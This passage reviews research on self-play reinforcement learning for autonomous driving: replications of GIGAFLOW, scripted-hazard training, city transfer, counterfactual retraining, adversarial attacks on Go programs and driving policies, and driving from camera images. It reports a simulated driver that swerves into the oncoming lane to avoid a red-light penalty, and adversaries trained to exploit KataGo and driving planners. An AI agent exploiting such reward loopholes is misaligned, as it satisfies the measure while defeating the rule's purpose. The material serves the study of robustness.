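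Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of the red-light violations and attributed about 84% of them to a difference in definitions. Their simulator penalises a vehicle that touches a stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises one that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

In the other 16%, the driver avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and passing beside the simulated stop line, which spans only the lane that leads into the junction. At the weights used in the test, two seconds of driving against the traffic reduced the reward by about 0.5 points, half the penalty for crossing the line.

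GIGAFLOW's drivers rarely ran red lights, although the Tartu team believes its own traffic lights and red-light penalty work in much the same way. The penalty for driving on the wrong side of the road is about the same in both systems, so it does not explain the difference either.

The drivers left the planned route in 45% of the CARLA runs, often at junctions where stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. They got stuck in 17% of runs. In one typical case, the driver pulled out to pass a car and met another one head-on. Both braked in time, but neither gave way. If both cars had been driven by copies of the same policy, one might have learned to make room, but CARLA's cars had not learned to do this.

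On Waymax, both Tartu drivers covered more distance than the recorded humans, so their scores are the percentage of scenes in which they neither collided nor left the road. The Transformer failed in 3.7% of scenes, over four times GIGAFLOW's 0.8%. It still scored higher than behaviour cloning, which scored 94.3.

The team examined 56 of the failures. In about a third, the tested car clipped the edge of the road, sometimes with its rear end while turning away. Another fifth began with a vehicle appearing in front of or inside the tested car. The rest included driving into a car that braked, passing too closely and cutting into another vehicle's lane.

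### Who gives way

The Tartu team also tested which traffic rules the Transformer had learned without being rewarded for them. In 63 scenarios, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road with a give-way line. The cars would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases and the car on the side road in 41%. When the researchers hid the lines, the outcome changed in just one scenario.

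With 63 scenarios, a split of 59% to 41% is consistent with no preference for either road. The two copies reliably settled who went first, but they used some other cue, presumably their positions and speeds. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

Stop signs in CARLA showed the same pattern. Of 117 violations, 62% happened where the driver had nobody to give way to. In 24%, the driver stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The driver had learned fairly well to give way to other vehicles, which is the purpose of the rule, but it had not learned to stop at the sign itself. This is unsurprising, since its training never penalised it for running a stop sign.

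The driver's behaviour towards pedestrians was less consistent. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. Pedestrians in training walked fixed paths and never hesitated or turned back, so training did little to teach the driver that passing close behind one might be risky.

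It learned to turn from the correct lane. In 128 scenarios where it started in the wrong lane, it failed to change lanes in time only once. However, it changed lanes just 1 to 3 seconds before left turns, while for right turns it usually changed lanes almost immediately.

### How dangerous careless drivers are

Sisask and colleagues measured how much more often careless drivers crash, which the analysis of GIGAFLOW's driving styles had not determined. They used their own system and measured over the last tenth of the Transformer's training. The collision weight in that system is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the table counts drivers with a weight below 0.1 as careless.

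| Pair of drivers | Share of all pairs | Share of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both careless | 1% | 8% |
| At least one careless | 19% | 49% |
| Neither careless | 81% | 51% |

A pair with at least one careless driver was therefore about four times as likely to collide as a pair without one, and a pair of careless drivers about 13 times as likely. If one driver had a low weight, the other's weight made little difference. The most careful drivers were barely better than moderately careful ones at avoiding careless drivers. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision depends on both drivers, and that there is a limit to what one can do alone.

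The ratios are probably lower in GIGAFLOW, where part of the collision penalty applies to every driver. In the Tartu version, the weight multiplies the whole penalty, so a driver with a weight of zero gets no penalty for crashing. A crash also doesn't end the trip for a driver with a weight below 0.5.

### Why the Tartu drivers fell short

The Tartu networks differed from GIGAFLOW's in size, experience, maps and rewards, and no experiment tested these possible causes separately. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

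**Rewards and rules.** The inspected recordings directly support this explanation. Most of the red-light violations in them came from mismatched definitions, and the rest came from a loophole. Failures to stop at stop signs are expected when there is no penalty for them. This explanation accounts for much of the gap in infractions on CARLA, but not for the routes that the drivers failed to complete or the failures on Waymax, where running a light or a stop sign is not penalized.

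The Transformer trained on 57 years of driving. After 95 years, or $10^{10}$ transitions, GIGAFLOW's drivers could only sometimes merge out of the leftmost lane at a bottleneck, so longer training would probably help the Transformer. But of the two Tartu networks, the one with more experience did not do better. The max-pooling network had eleven times as much as the Transformer, yet it completed less of its routes and scored lower on Waymax.

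In the team's preliminary experiments, larger networks were hardly more capable. An advantage that appears only late in training may not show up in such experiments, and the team still lists larger models among its next steps.

**Maps.** GIGAFLOW trained on distorted versions of CARLA's roads, but the Tartu drivers did not. Sisask and colleagues suspect that this is why their drivers stopped in the middle of tight turns. An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that maps matter less than one might expect. They trained five drivers, each on a different set of roads, and tested them on Waymo scenes and in the four nuPlan cities. The driver trained on only five CARLA towns reached an average realism score of 0.720 and a safety score of 0.722, compared with 0.731 and 0.740 for the best of the five drivers. But none of these tests used CARLA's routes, and each combination of training and test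 roads was tested on only about 100 scenes.

A difference in navigation may also have contributed. GIGAFLOW gives its drivers the remaining driving distance from every nearby lane point, while the Tartu drivers observe only the positions of their next two waypoints. The Tartu drivers have to work out how to reach each waypoint, so they can more easily take a wrong turn, and wrong turns were the main reason for incomplete routes.

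### TerraZero and its scripted hazards

Wu and colleagues designed TerraZero in response to what they consider three weaknesses of GIGAFLOW:

- It trains on variants of a few synthetic maps.
- Its scenes contain only policy-driven road users and generic obstacles, without construction zones, accident sites, cars parked along the kerb or jaywalkers.
- It moves everything from a pedestrian to a truck by the same bicycle model.

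TerraZero takes roads from real maps and fills them with a random mix of scripted road users and obstacles. These include cones and workers that close a lane, clusters of crashed cars, and pedestrians who cross alone, in groups or away from crosswalks. Some of the moving cars follow a cautious, normal or assertive version of IDM. Others use a planner like PDM-Closed, which simulates several possible trajectories and picks the best. TerraZero also has separate movement models for pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks. It hides the destination from 30% of the learning vehicles, so they must drive sensibly without one.

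The resulting driver scored 94.19 on nuPlan's Val14, about level with Mosaic and 0.4 points above GIGAFLOW. It scored 99.0 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with GIGAFLOW's 98.4. On interPlan, the benchmark of unusual scenes, it scored 70.9. The best earlier planner in the paper's comparison, a rule-based one that weighs 60 candidate trajectories at each step, scored 63.7.

The interPlan result is the strongest evidence that scripted hazards help, but it doesn't show that the driver is robust to unforeseen situations. The benchmark consists of construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers, stopped vehicles, overtaking and lane changes, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge resemble scenes their driver had already practised. The official set has only 80 scenes, so chance could also have affected the score, although the driver scored about the same, 71.3, on a larger set of 335.

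The Val14 score is also a weaker test of generalization than GIGAFLOW's. TerraZero's driver trained on nuPlan's maps among IDM cars, and nuPlan tests it with the same kinds of roads and cars. GIGAFLOW had trained with neither nuPlan's maps nor IDM cars. Wu and colleagues also chose reward weights separately for each benchmark, though they used one network throughout. They criticise the 60-candidate planner for similarly needing different settings on the two benchmarks.

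In their transfer experiment, drivers trained on synthetic towns did almost as well as the others, which undermines their first criticism of GIGAFLOW. The result supports their broader argument that varied traffic matters more than the source of the roads, but a direct test would be to train again without the scripted road users. The comparison with other planners cannot isolate the effect of the scripted road users, because those planners differ in everything else as well.

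TerraZero's speed lead over GIGAFLOW is smaller than it appears in the published table. The table lists GIGAFLOW at 530,000 steps a second and TerraZero at 2.8 million, both on eight GPUs. But the GIGAFLOW figure excludes the effect of advantage filtering, which more than doubles GIGAFLOW's speed.

### Self-play drivers in eight kinds of traffic

TerraZero's mixture of drivers addresses a problem that *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* measured. That paper's benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes and 1,000 difficult ones, selected for features such as crossing paths, near misses, dense traffic and required lane changes. The same planner drives one car through each scene several times, and a different kind of driver controls the other vehicles each time.

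Three of these kinds come from a single network conditioned on aggressive, normal or cautious reward weights. SMART is a network that imitates recorded traffic. The table compares the benchmark's self-play driver with PDM-Closed on the difficult scenes. The self-play driver has a fixed reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road.

| Other drivers | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: goals reached | PDM-Closed: at-fault collisions | PDM-Closed: goals reached |
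|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play driver | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Aggressive | 0.9% | 96.2% | 0.6% | 35.2% |
| Mixed | 3.1% | 86.8% | 1.1% | 25.4% |
| Normal | 3.4% | 88.8% | 0.7% | 30.4% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 31.3% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 76.0% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| Human replay | 21.2% | 63.7% | 3.1% | 21.2% |

The self-play driver had at least six times as many at-fault collisions among normal, cautious, IDM and SMART drivers as among copies of itself. It did almost as well among aggressive drivers as among copies, probably because aggressive drivers resemble it most, since nothing in its reward discourages haste. It had more trouble with cautious drivers, perhaps because they hesitate where a copy would have driven on.

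The 21.2% figure for human replay overstates the danger, because replayed drivers do not brake or swerve. But when SMART drove the tested car among the same replayed traffic, it had at-fault collisions in 8.7% of scenes. A large part of the 21.2% therefore seems to come from the self-play driver, which does not match the timing of human traffic.

PDM-Closed is safer but cannot change lanes, so it fails to reach most goals in these scenes. On the benchmark's overall score, the self-play driver beat PDM-Closed and SMART in all eight kinds of traffic on the difficult scenes, while PDM-Closed led in all eight on the random scenes. The self-play driver had learned to negotiate, which matters little in everyday driving.

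A version trained on nuPlan's maps scored 67.2 on nuPlan's Val14, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93.8. Reward conditioning may explain part of the difference, but the benchmark's developers did not test this directly. They used the conditioned network to drive the tested car only when the other cars were IDM cars, and they mainly compared its three styles with each other. GIGAFLOW also had ten times as much training, a larger network and a more detailed reward.

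They propose a less demanding remedy, a hybrid in which PDM-Closed drives until all its candidate trajectories fail and the self-play driver then takes over. The hybrid scored 92.5 on Val14, but when the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving, it still had at-fault collisions in 14.6% of the difficult scenes.

### Moving to a new city

Wang and colleagues used self-play to prepare a driver for unfamiliar roads. Companies usually collect human driving data in each new city, which is slow and expensive. NOMAD needs only a map, the speed limits and a rough estimate of how dense the traffic is:

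1. A network learns to imitate human drivers in Boston from 3,200 recorded scenes.
2. A generator places cars and goals at random on the map of Singapore, for a total of 25,600 scenes.
3. Copies of the network drive all the cars and continue learning by PPO, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.75 each for a collision or leaving the road.
4. An extra penalty keeps the network close to the Boston policy, so that it does not lose its human-like style.

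Without adaptation, the Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of the Singapore test scenes. After a billion steps of self-play, the success rate was between 87% and 94%, depending on the saved version of the network. Its realism score rose from 0.68 to between 0.76 and 0.77, compared with 0.81 for recorded human driving. A policy that imitated 3,200 scenes from Singapore succeeded in only 55% of cases.

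Most of the improvement came from learning to stay on the road rather than from learning to handle traffic. The share of episodes in which a car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, which accounts for about 35 of the 50 percentage points gained. Collisions occurred in only 3.9% of episodes at the start and 0.7% at the end. The same policy drove every car in these tests, so they cannot show whether it is compatible with Singapore's human drivers.

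Self-play from scratch on the Singapore map achieved near-perfect success without any human data, but the driving was less realistic. Self-play in Boston helped much less than self-play in Singapore. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a driver learns through self-play is largely specific to the city.

The transfer experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests the opposite. A driver they trained only in US cities, where traffic keeps right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where it keeps left. A driver whose training included Singapore scored 0.748.

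The studies measured different things, but their training also differed in ways that could explain the disagreement. TerraZero penalises driving against the lane direction and varies the vehicles and rewards, so its drivers can learn to follow whichever lane they are in. NOMAD's reward has no term for lane direction, and its network starts by imitating people who all drive on the same side of the road. In the reverse transfer, from Singapore to Boston, the unadapted policy kept to the left and crashed head-on. Policies trained by self-play may therefore need practice on a new city's map unless the reward describes the rules of the road.

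### Shared results and design choices

Self-play drivers rarely hit copies of themselves, whichever group trains them. Collision rates were low in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* and NOMAD, and TerraZero's simulated traffic had a rate of 0.6% when one policy drove all road users. The Tartu drivers had no collisions in their junction tests. Drivers also learn to negotiate for space without any reward for right of way, as the Tartu tests show.

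Whether self-play drivers obey human rules and drive smoothly depends on the reward. TerraZero penalises drivers that do not wait at a stop sign for a set time. The Tartu team left out such a penalty, and their drivers stopped only when they needed to. GIGAFLOW and TerraZero both penalise harsh acceleration and score above 96 for comfort on nuPlan, while the self-play driver in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* has no such penalty and scores 39. Crediting self-play alone with GIGAFLOW's natural driving style is therefore misleading.

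Other groups have found GIGAFLOW's robustness among unfamiliar drivers the hardest result to repeat. GIGAFLOW scored high among IDM cars without training with them. TerraZero matched those scores, but it trained with IDM cars. The Tartu drivers and the one in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* did much worse, with far less experience and smaller networks. None of the four groups includes an equivalent of GIGAFLOW's 3 million kilometres between incidents in its main results.

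## Hostile drivers and imperfect perception

A driving policy that has one incident every 3 million kilometres among copies of itself may still have a weakness that a hostile driver could trigger at any junction. Self-play traffic contains no driver that looks for such weaknesses. Most self-play systems also give the policy an exact list of the road users around it, while a real car must detect them from camera images and other sensor data.

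### Exploitability and the average crash rate

The exploitability of a policy $\pi$, its extra loss to the worst possible opponent, can be written for a two-player zero-sum game as

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\mu}\,u(\mu,\pi)-v^{*}$$

Here $u(\mu,\pi)$ is the average payoff of an opponent with policy $\mu$, and $v^{*}$ is the opponent's payoff if both sides play perfectly. Nobody can compute this maximum in a game as large as Go. But *Adversarial Policies* (2019) points out that training a single adversary gives a lower bound on it, because the worst-case opponent does at least as well as that adversary.

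A low average crash rate, by contrast, gives no upper bound. The average depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs:

$$\text{incidents per km}=\sum_k f_k\,p_k$$

where $f_k$ is the number of encounters of kind $k$ per kilometre and $p_k$ is the probability that such an encounter ends in an incident. If the total is one incident in 3 million km, an encounter that comes up once in 3 million km could end in a crash every time. An encounter that never comes up in the test could have any crash probability at all. An attacker who knows how to set up the fatal encounter raises $f_k$ from once in 3 million km to once per junction, and the old average then means nothing.

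A determined attacker can hit even a perfect driver, so for driving, the definition should depend on how much worse the tested driver does than a good driver would in the same attack. Zhang and colleagues applied this idea by requiring their teacher to drive through its own traps without crashing.

### The attacks on Go programs

Go provides the best-known evidence that strong self-play programs can be highly exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary played by the normal rules and could query KataGo's network but not read its weights.

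The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, choosing each move without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack. The second adversary led KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Even at 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of games.

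Both adversaries lost to human amateurs, so they must have beaten the Go program by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing well. The second attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-play removes the weaknesses that are easy to find, because the program's copies find them during training, but leaves the ones the copies never find.

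Attempts at defence had limited success. According to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), researchers who had trained adversaries against simulated robots also retrained a victim against a finished adversary. The victim learned to resist that adversary but lost to a new one. KataGo's core weakness likewise remained after training against the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes three further defences: practising from positions that occur in the attack, several rounds in which attacker and defender take turns to improve, and a different type of neural network. The program trained over several rounds resisted the original attack, but this defence had the same weakness as practising from attack positions.

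Driving differs from Go in ways that matter for this comparison:

- **Defence has a price.** In Go, there is no fundamental conflict between playing well and resisting attacks. On the road, a driver that expects every car to swerve at it would never merge. *Reducing Exploitability* calls driving "semi-competitive" and warns that the best policy against adversaries may do badly in ordinary traffic.
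- **Some attacks have no answer.** KataGo could have beaten its adversaries, as amateurs did. A car that another vehicle rams while it waits at a red light has no good move.
- **Attackers pay too.** The Go adversary risked nothing, while a driver who causes a crash is usually in it.
- **Access is harder.** The Go adversary practised on a copy of its victim. Apple has not released GIGAFLOW's policy, so an attacker would have to practise on a different one and hope that the attack transfers, as it did in Go.

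The varied rewards and scripted erratic drivers in GIGAFLOW's training traffic may also have removed some weaknesses that plain self-play would leave. But GIGAFLOW's policy doesn't search ahead, and KataGo was easiest to beat when it played without search.

### Attacks on driving policies

There seems to be no published test of GIGAFLOW against a trained adversary. Its developers came closest in a demonstration with scripted cars, which did not adapt to the policy's weaknesses.

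Older experiments attacked other kinds of drivers. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) trained 100 adversaries against each of two lane-changing programs, one rule-based and one learned. Both programs had low success rates under attack, and the adversaries did better against the learned one, which had been trained only in ordinary traffic. *Reducing Exploitability* cites a study in which drivers trained to imitate people were vulnerable even to adversaries that could cause only preventable collisions.

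These findings make it likely that a self-play driver has exploitable weaknesses, but do not show how serious the weaknesses are. One may be relying too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, which Sisask and colleagues list among the likely reasons for the Tartu drivers' poor results. An adversary could exploit this simply by refusing to cooperate.

### CounterPlay

Self-play drivers also keep some of their weaknesses when nobody attacks them. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, collected situations in which a self-play driver failed and tested whether it would have succeeded with a different driving style. Such "what if" runs are called counterfactuals. Their starting policy had trained for 100 billion steps with reward conditioning, following the recipe in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. After each failure they selected, the method works as follows:

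1. **Go back.** The simulator stores its complete state every half second. The method looks at the states from 0.5 to 6 seconds before the failure and restarts from the latest one that still looked promising. The critic's estimate there must be at least halfway between its highest value in that period and its value at the failure.
2. **Retry.** The same policy drives on from there with five different sets of reward weights, from cautious to aggressive. The other vehicles keep their own weights and react.
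3. **Check for harm.** A retry counts only if the driver completes its task and no other vehicle has a new or earlier crash or leaves the road as a result.
4. **Repeat.** The best retry has to succeed again with fresh random draws.
5. **Learn.** The policy trains to drive as it did in the successful retry, but with its usual reward weights.

About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those succeeded again in step 4.

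Wei and colleagues continued training with this method and nine alternatives for one billion steps each, 1% of the original training. They tested the resulting drivers on BehaviorBench, the benchmark with eight kinds of traffic. A driver scores zero for a scene if it misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane keeping.

On the difficult scenes, the starting policy scored 58.5 out of 100, and CounterPlay raised this to 66.6. The nine alternatives, which included continuing with ordinary self-play, restarting shortly before failures, and using earlier versions of the policy as traffic, all ended between 58.3 and 58.8. On randomly chosen scenes, CounterPlay raised the score from 66.8 to 75.9, while the best alternative reached 69.9.

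The policy improved mostly by becoming more decisive. On the difficult scenes, 23.1% of the starting policy's runs timed out, often while it waited for a gap, and only 3.8% ended in a collision that was its fault. Compared with continued self-play, CounterPlay gained about 9.5 percentage points by fixing timeouts and 1.6 by fixing collisions, but lost 0.8 on tasks that the policy had previously completed.

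This raises the question of whether the policy simply became more aggressive. Wei and colleagues therefore trained two more versions that imitated the policy's own aggressive or cautious style in all situations, and compared them on the difficult scenes:

| Policy | Score, normal weights | At-fault collisions | Score, aggressive weights | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.5 | 3.8% | 69.9 | 4.4% |
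| Continued self-play | 58.7 | 2.2% | 69.5 | 3.1% |
| Imitates the aggressive style | 65.4 | 4.5% | 66.2 | 5.1% |
| Imitates the cautious style | 61.2 | 1.9% | 68.9 | 2.2% |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.6% | 73.6 | 1.9% |

With normal weights, imitating the aggressive style achieved 85% of CounterPlay's gain over continued self-play, but with twice as many collisions. CounterPlay's advantage is that it learned when to be assertive. Its collision rate was slightly higher than that of continued self-play at the normal setting and clearly lower at the aggressive setting.

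None of this traffic was hostile, since the eight kinds of drivers stayed fixed and nothing searched for weaknesses in the improved policy. But after 100 billion steps, more of the same training fixed very few of a large group of failures, while a targeted search fixed nearly half of the timeouts. Wei and colleagues used only one starting policy, so the result may not hold for drivers trained differently.

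### Training against an adversary

Methods that do train an adversary offer a comparison, although neither of the two recent examples starts from a self-play driver. The method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, called ADV-0, trains one car in Waymo scenes. A second network proposes trajectories for an attacking vehicle. The ideal attacker would choose a trajectory $Y$ with probability

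$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y)\ \propto\ P_{\text{normal}}(Y)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J(\pi,Y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{normal}}$ is the trajectory's probability in ordinary traffic, $J(\pi,Y)$ is the driver's return when it meets that trajectory, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the attacker favours harmful ones. At very low $\tau$, the attacker always picks the worst case and overwhelms the driver early in training. At very high $\tau$, it becomes little more than random traffic.

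The attacker minimises the whole return, so it learns to block the driver or push it off its route as well as to hit it. Running a full simulation for every candidate would be too slow, so the method estimates $J$ by comparing the candidate with the driver's recent trajectories in the same scene. It then pairs the candidates, trains the attacker to prefer the more harmful one in each pair, and trains the driver against the updated attacker.

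The table gives crash rates for drivers with different training, averaged over six learning algorithms. CAT is an earlier adversarial method.

| Training traffic | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes under ADV-0 attacks | Average over five kinds of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 32.0% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
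| ADV-0, attacker does not learn | 16.7% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| Full ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 24.0% |

Training with ADV-0 cut crashes by a quarter on average, and it helped against attackers that the drivers had not practised with. It even helped in ordinary recorded traffic, where it might have made them worse. However, before this training the drivers crashed in a fifth of ordinary scenes, so they had much to gain from any harder practice. The result is therefore little evidence of whether ADV-0 would help a driver like GIGAFLOW, which collided in fewer than 1% of scenes on Waymax.

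ADV-0 also comes with a theorem that puts a floor under the driver's return in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $D$ measures how far the attacker's behaviour departs from ordinary traffic. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is about $140\,V_{\max}$, so the floor drops below zero once $D$ exceeds roughly 0.00005. An attacker that stays under this limit would barely differ from ordinary traffic. The theorem therefore explains why the method restrains its adversary, but it does not guarantee safety in practice.

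Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, started from a much stronger driver, a planner called Plan-R1. Their adversary is a world model, a network that predicts how the surrounding traffic will move. They gave it an extra input that marks up to two vehicles as attackers, and trained it to make the planner fail. To measure how much attacker $i$ contributes, they run the scene again with that vehicle back in its normal role:

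$$\Delta_i=U(\text{all attackers except } i)-U(\text{all attackers})$$

where $U$ is the planner's result. A vehicle that makes no difference earns no credit, while one that matters only in combination with a partner still does. Nie and colleagues call the method self-play because planner and adversary share the same way of representing traffic, but the two pursue opposite goals.

The adversary is trained first, then frozen while the planner trains against it. The training objective compares the planner with the original Plan-R1 under the same attack, so scenes in which both fail add nothing. A penalty also keeps the planner close to its original behaviour in normal traffic.

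The planner's score rose from 77.5 to 80.1 on difficult nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic, and from 34.9 to 40.7 on rare situations derived from interPlan. When Nie and colleagues let the adversary control the traffic, Plan-R1 lost 4.2 points and the retrained planner lost 3.1, so about three quarters of the loss remained after retraining.

The attack was mild. Across seven planners, the average score fell only from 70.2 to 67.5, mostly because the attackers slowed the planners down. Collision scores changed by less than two points, and for two planners they improved. The largest fall in collision score, from 93.4 to 91.5, was for the planner that had trained against this same adversary. The results are therefore better evidence of how planners handle obstructive traffic than of how they handle drivers who try to cause a crash.

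The experiments also confirm that defending against hostile drivers can make a strong driver worse at ordinary driving. Without the penalty for changing its normal behaviour, the planner did slightly better on the difficult scenes, but its score on ordinary ones fell from 90.7 to 88.6. Training the planner and adversary at the same time was unstable, with one of three runs failing, and took more than twice as much computing.

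Neither study runs the experiment needed to determine whether self-play needs an adversary. That experiment would involve training an adversary against a strong self-play driver, counting only the crashes the driver could have avoided, and comparing further self-play with adversarial training with equal compute.

### What exact object lists give away

An attacker can target a driving policy's perception without using another car. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites an experiment in which small, carefully chosen changes to what a policy perceived made it take entirely different actions. Ordinary perception errors are far more common, though they are not chosen to do harm. A real perception system may miss a cyclist, detect a car that does not exist or misjudge a speed.

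Training only on exact lists gives a policy no incentive to allow for such errors. The policy can also come to depend on information that a car would not have. GIGAFLOW's drivers, for instance, have no memory, and they hardly need one in training because a pedestrian who steps behind a truck can stay on the list. On a real car, the pedestrian would disappear from the list, and a driver without memory would stop taking them into account.

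Yin and colleagues measured this dependence by training two policies in the same simulator, Pictura. One received exact lists, while the other, called Alberti, received rendered images from four cameras on its car. In 16 scenes, they removed nearby road users one at a time, 88,000 times in total, and recorded how much each policy's probability of braking changed. The more of a road user was hidden, the less Alberti responded to its removal. When the road user was completely hidden, Alberti did not respond at all, but the policy with exact lists still did.

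They then let each policy take over the same car as it approached a blind corner. When a hidden vehicle was coming, Alberti approached more slowly than the policy with exact lists, so it was further away when the vehicle appeared. When the road behind the corner was empty, Alberti drove just as cautiously, but the other policy accelerated. It had learned to use the information that nobody was there, which would be dangerous on a real road.

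### Pictura

Training from images takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to draw the scene for every driver at every step. Pictura keeps the drawings simple, with coloured boxes for road users, discs for traffic lights, and walls that block the view. It draws up to 2 million images a second on one H100 GPU, enough for 500,000 driving decisions. In full training on 32 GPUs, with images of only 96 by 54 pixels, it peaked at about 1.3 million decisions a second. At that rate, a run with as many decisions as GIGAFLOW's would take nine days.

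Alberti trained with ordinary PPO on the CARLA maps for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km. Yin and colleagues compared it with two policies given the same amount of training. One received the full, exact lists, while the other's lists left out some details that a car relying on cameras lacks, such as the speeds of others. In each test, the same policy drove all the cars.

| Test | Measure | Alberti (images) | Full lists | Reduced lists |
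|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA maps, medium traffic | At-fault collision rate | 6.0% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| | Red-light violation rate | 5.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| | Distance per infraction | 11.6 km | 33.5 km | 27.0 km |
| Waymo scenes, full traffic | At-fault collision rate | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| | Left the road | 1.4% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| | Reached the goal | 86% | 72% | 59% |

On the CARLA maps, images made driving harder, especially at traffic lights, which take up only a few pixels from a distance. Alberti did best on the unfamiliar Waymo roads. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the drawings, because artificial and real roads look much alike in them, while the raw distances and speeds in the lists differ more between the two.

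However, the policy with full lists is a weak stand-in for GIGAFLOW. It left the road in 6.7% of cases on the Waymo layouts, compared with 0.43% of Waymax scenes for GIGAFLOW. It drove 33.5 km between infractions, while GIGAFLOW drove 3 million km between incidents. The tests differ, since Pictura's count includes red lights and GIGAFLOW's test used only cautious drivers, which had also trained for twenty times as many steps. Still, the advantage of images on new roads might shrink against a stronger policy with full lists.

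Alberti has never driven from real camera images. Yin and colleagues leave that step to future work.

### Gigapixel and real camera images

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, did take that step. Their simulator, Gigapixel, also draws a simplified world of boxes, at 50,000 driving decisions a second on one GPU. The drawing is fast enough, but reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps, and running and updating a large image network that many times would cost too much. They therefore split the training into three stages:

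1. A small teacher policy learns from exact lists by self-play, in their own version of GIGAFLOW, for 25 billion steps.
2. A larger student network receives the rendered images and drives every car. From each situation the students get into, a copy of the simulation runs ahead with the teacher at the wheel, and the student learns to predict the teacher's trajectory. This takes 150 million steps.
3. The researchers pair real camera images with drawings of the same scenes. They retrain only the part of the network that processes images, until a real photo produces the same internal signals as the matching drawing.

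In a test with a smaller network, the second stage needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to reach the same score. Its drawback, which Yin and colleagues demonstrated at blind corners, is that the teacher knows what is behind the corner and the student has to copy the teacher's decisions without that information. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that such information may be impossible to recover.

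The student was tested in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recorded images and gives the student nearly photographic views. It scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. With extra training data on recovering from mistakes, the imitating network scored 38.1, almost as high as the student. Self-play helped more with a simpler network that proposes only one trajectory, which scored 33.2 with self-play and 20.7 with imitation.

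The third stage was essential. Without the requirement that internal signals match, the simpler network's score fell from 33.2 to 18.5, below that of the imitating version. Good driving decisions help little if the network misinterprets the images. Even the best student completed only half of its routes on average, whereas GIGAFLOW completed 99% on CARLA with perfect information. The benchmarks are too different to compare directly, but driving from realistic images is far from solved.

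HUGSIM's "Extreme" level combines imperfect perception with some vehicles that try to cause collisions. The self-play student scored lower on this level than the imitating driver, with 21.6 points against 32.5. Rowe and colleagues inspected the runs and found that the imitating driver tended to drive fast and so happened to escape its attackers, while the self-play student yielded to them and often got stuck. Across all levels, the self-play student's collisions happened at an average of 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitating driver.

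Yielding to an attacker may well be safer than outrunning one, and the score does not show which driver would injure fewer people. But a driver that anyone can stop by behaving aggressively has an exploitable weakness, even if it rarely crashes. Of these tests, this one comes closest to attacking a self-play driver, though the attackers had not trained against that driver specifically.

### Public roads

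The published results for GIGAFLOW, the Tartu drivers, Alberti and Gigapixel come from simulators and recorded data, and none of these systems drove a car on a road. Rowe and colleagues call HUGSIM and NAVSIM-v2 "real-world benchmarks", referring to the origin of the images. Sisask and colleagues want to deploy a self-play driver in Tartu and describe their work as a step towards that. They name scale, reward design and incomplete information about the surroundings as the main obstacles.

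It is therefore unclear whether any self-play driver has been tested on a public road. Rowe's and Yin's teams include researchers from Torc Robotics and Valeo, which develop driving technology, so companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

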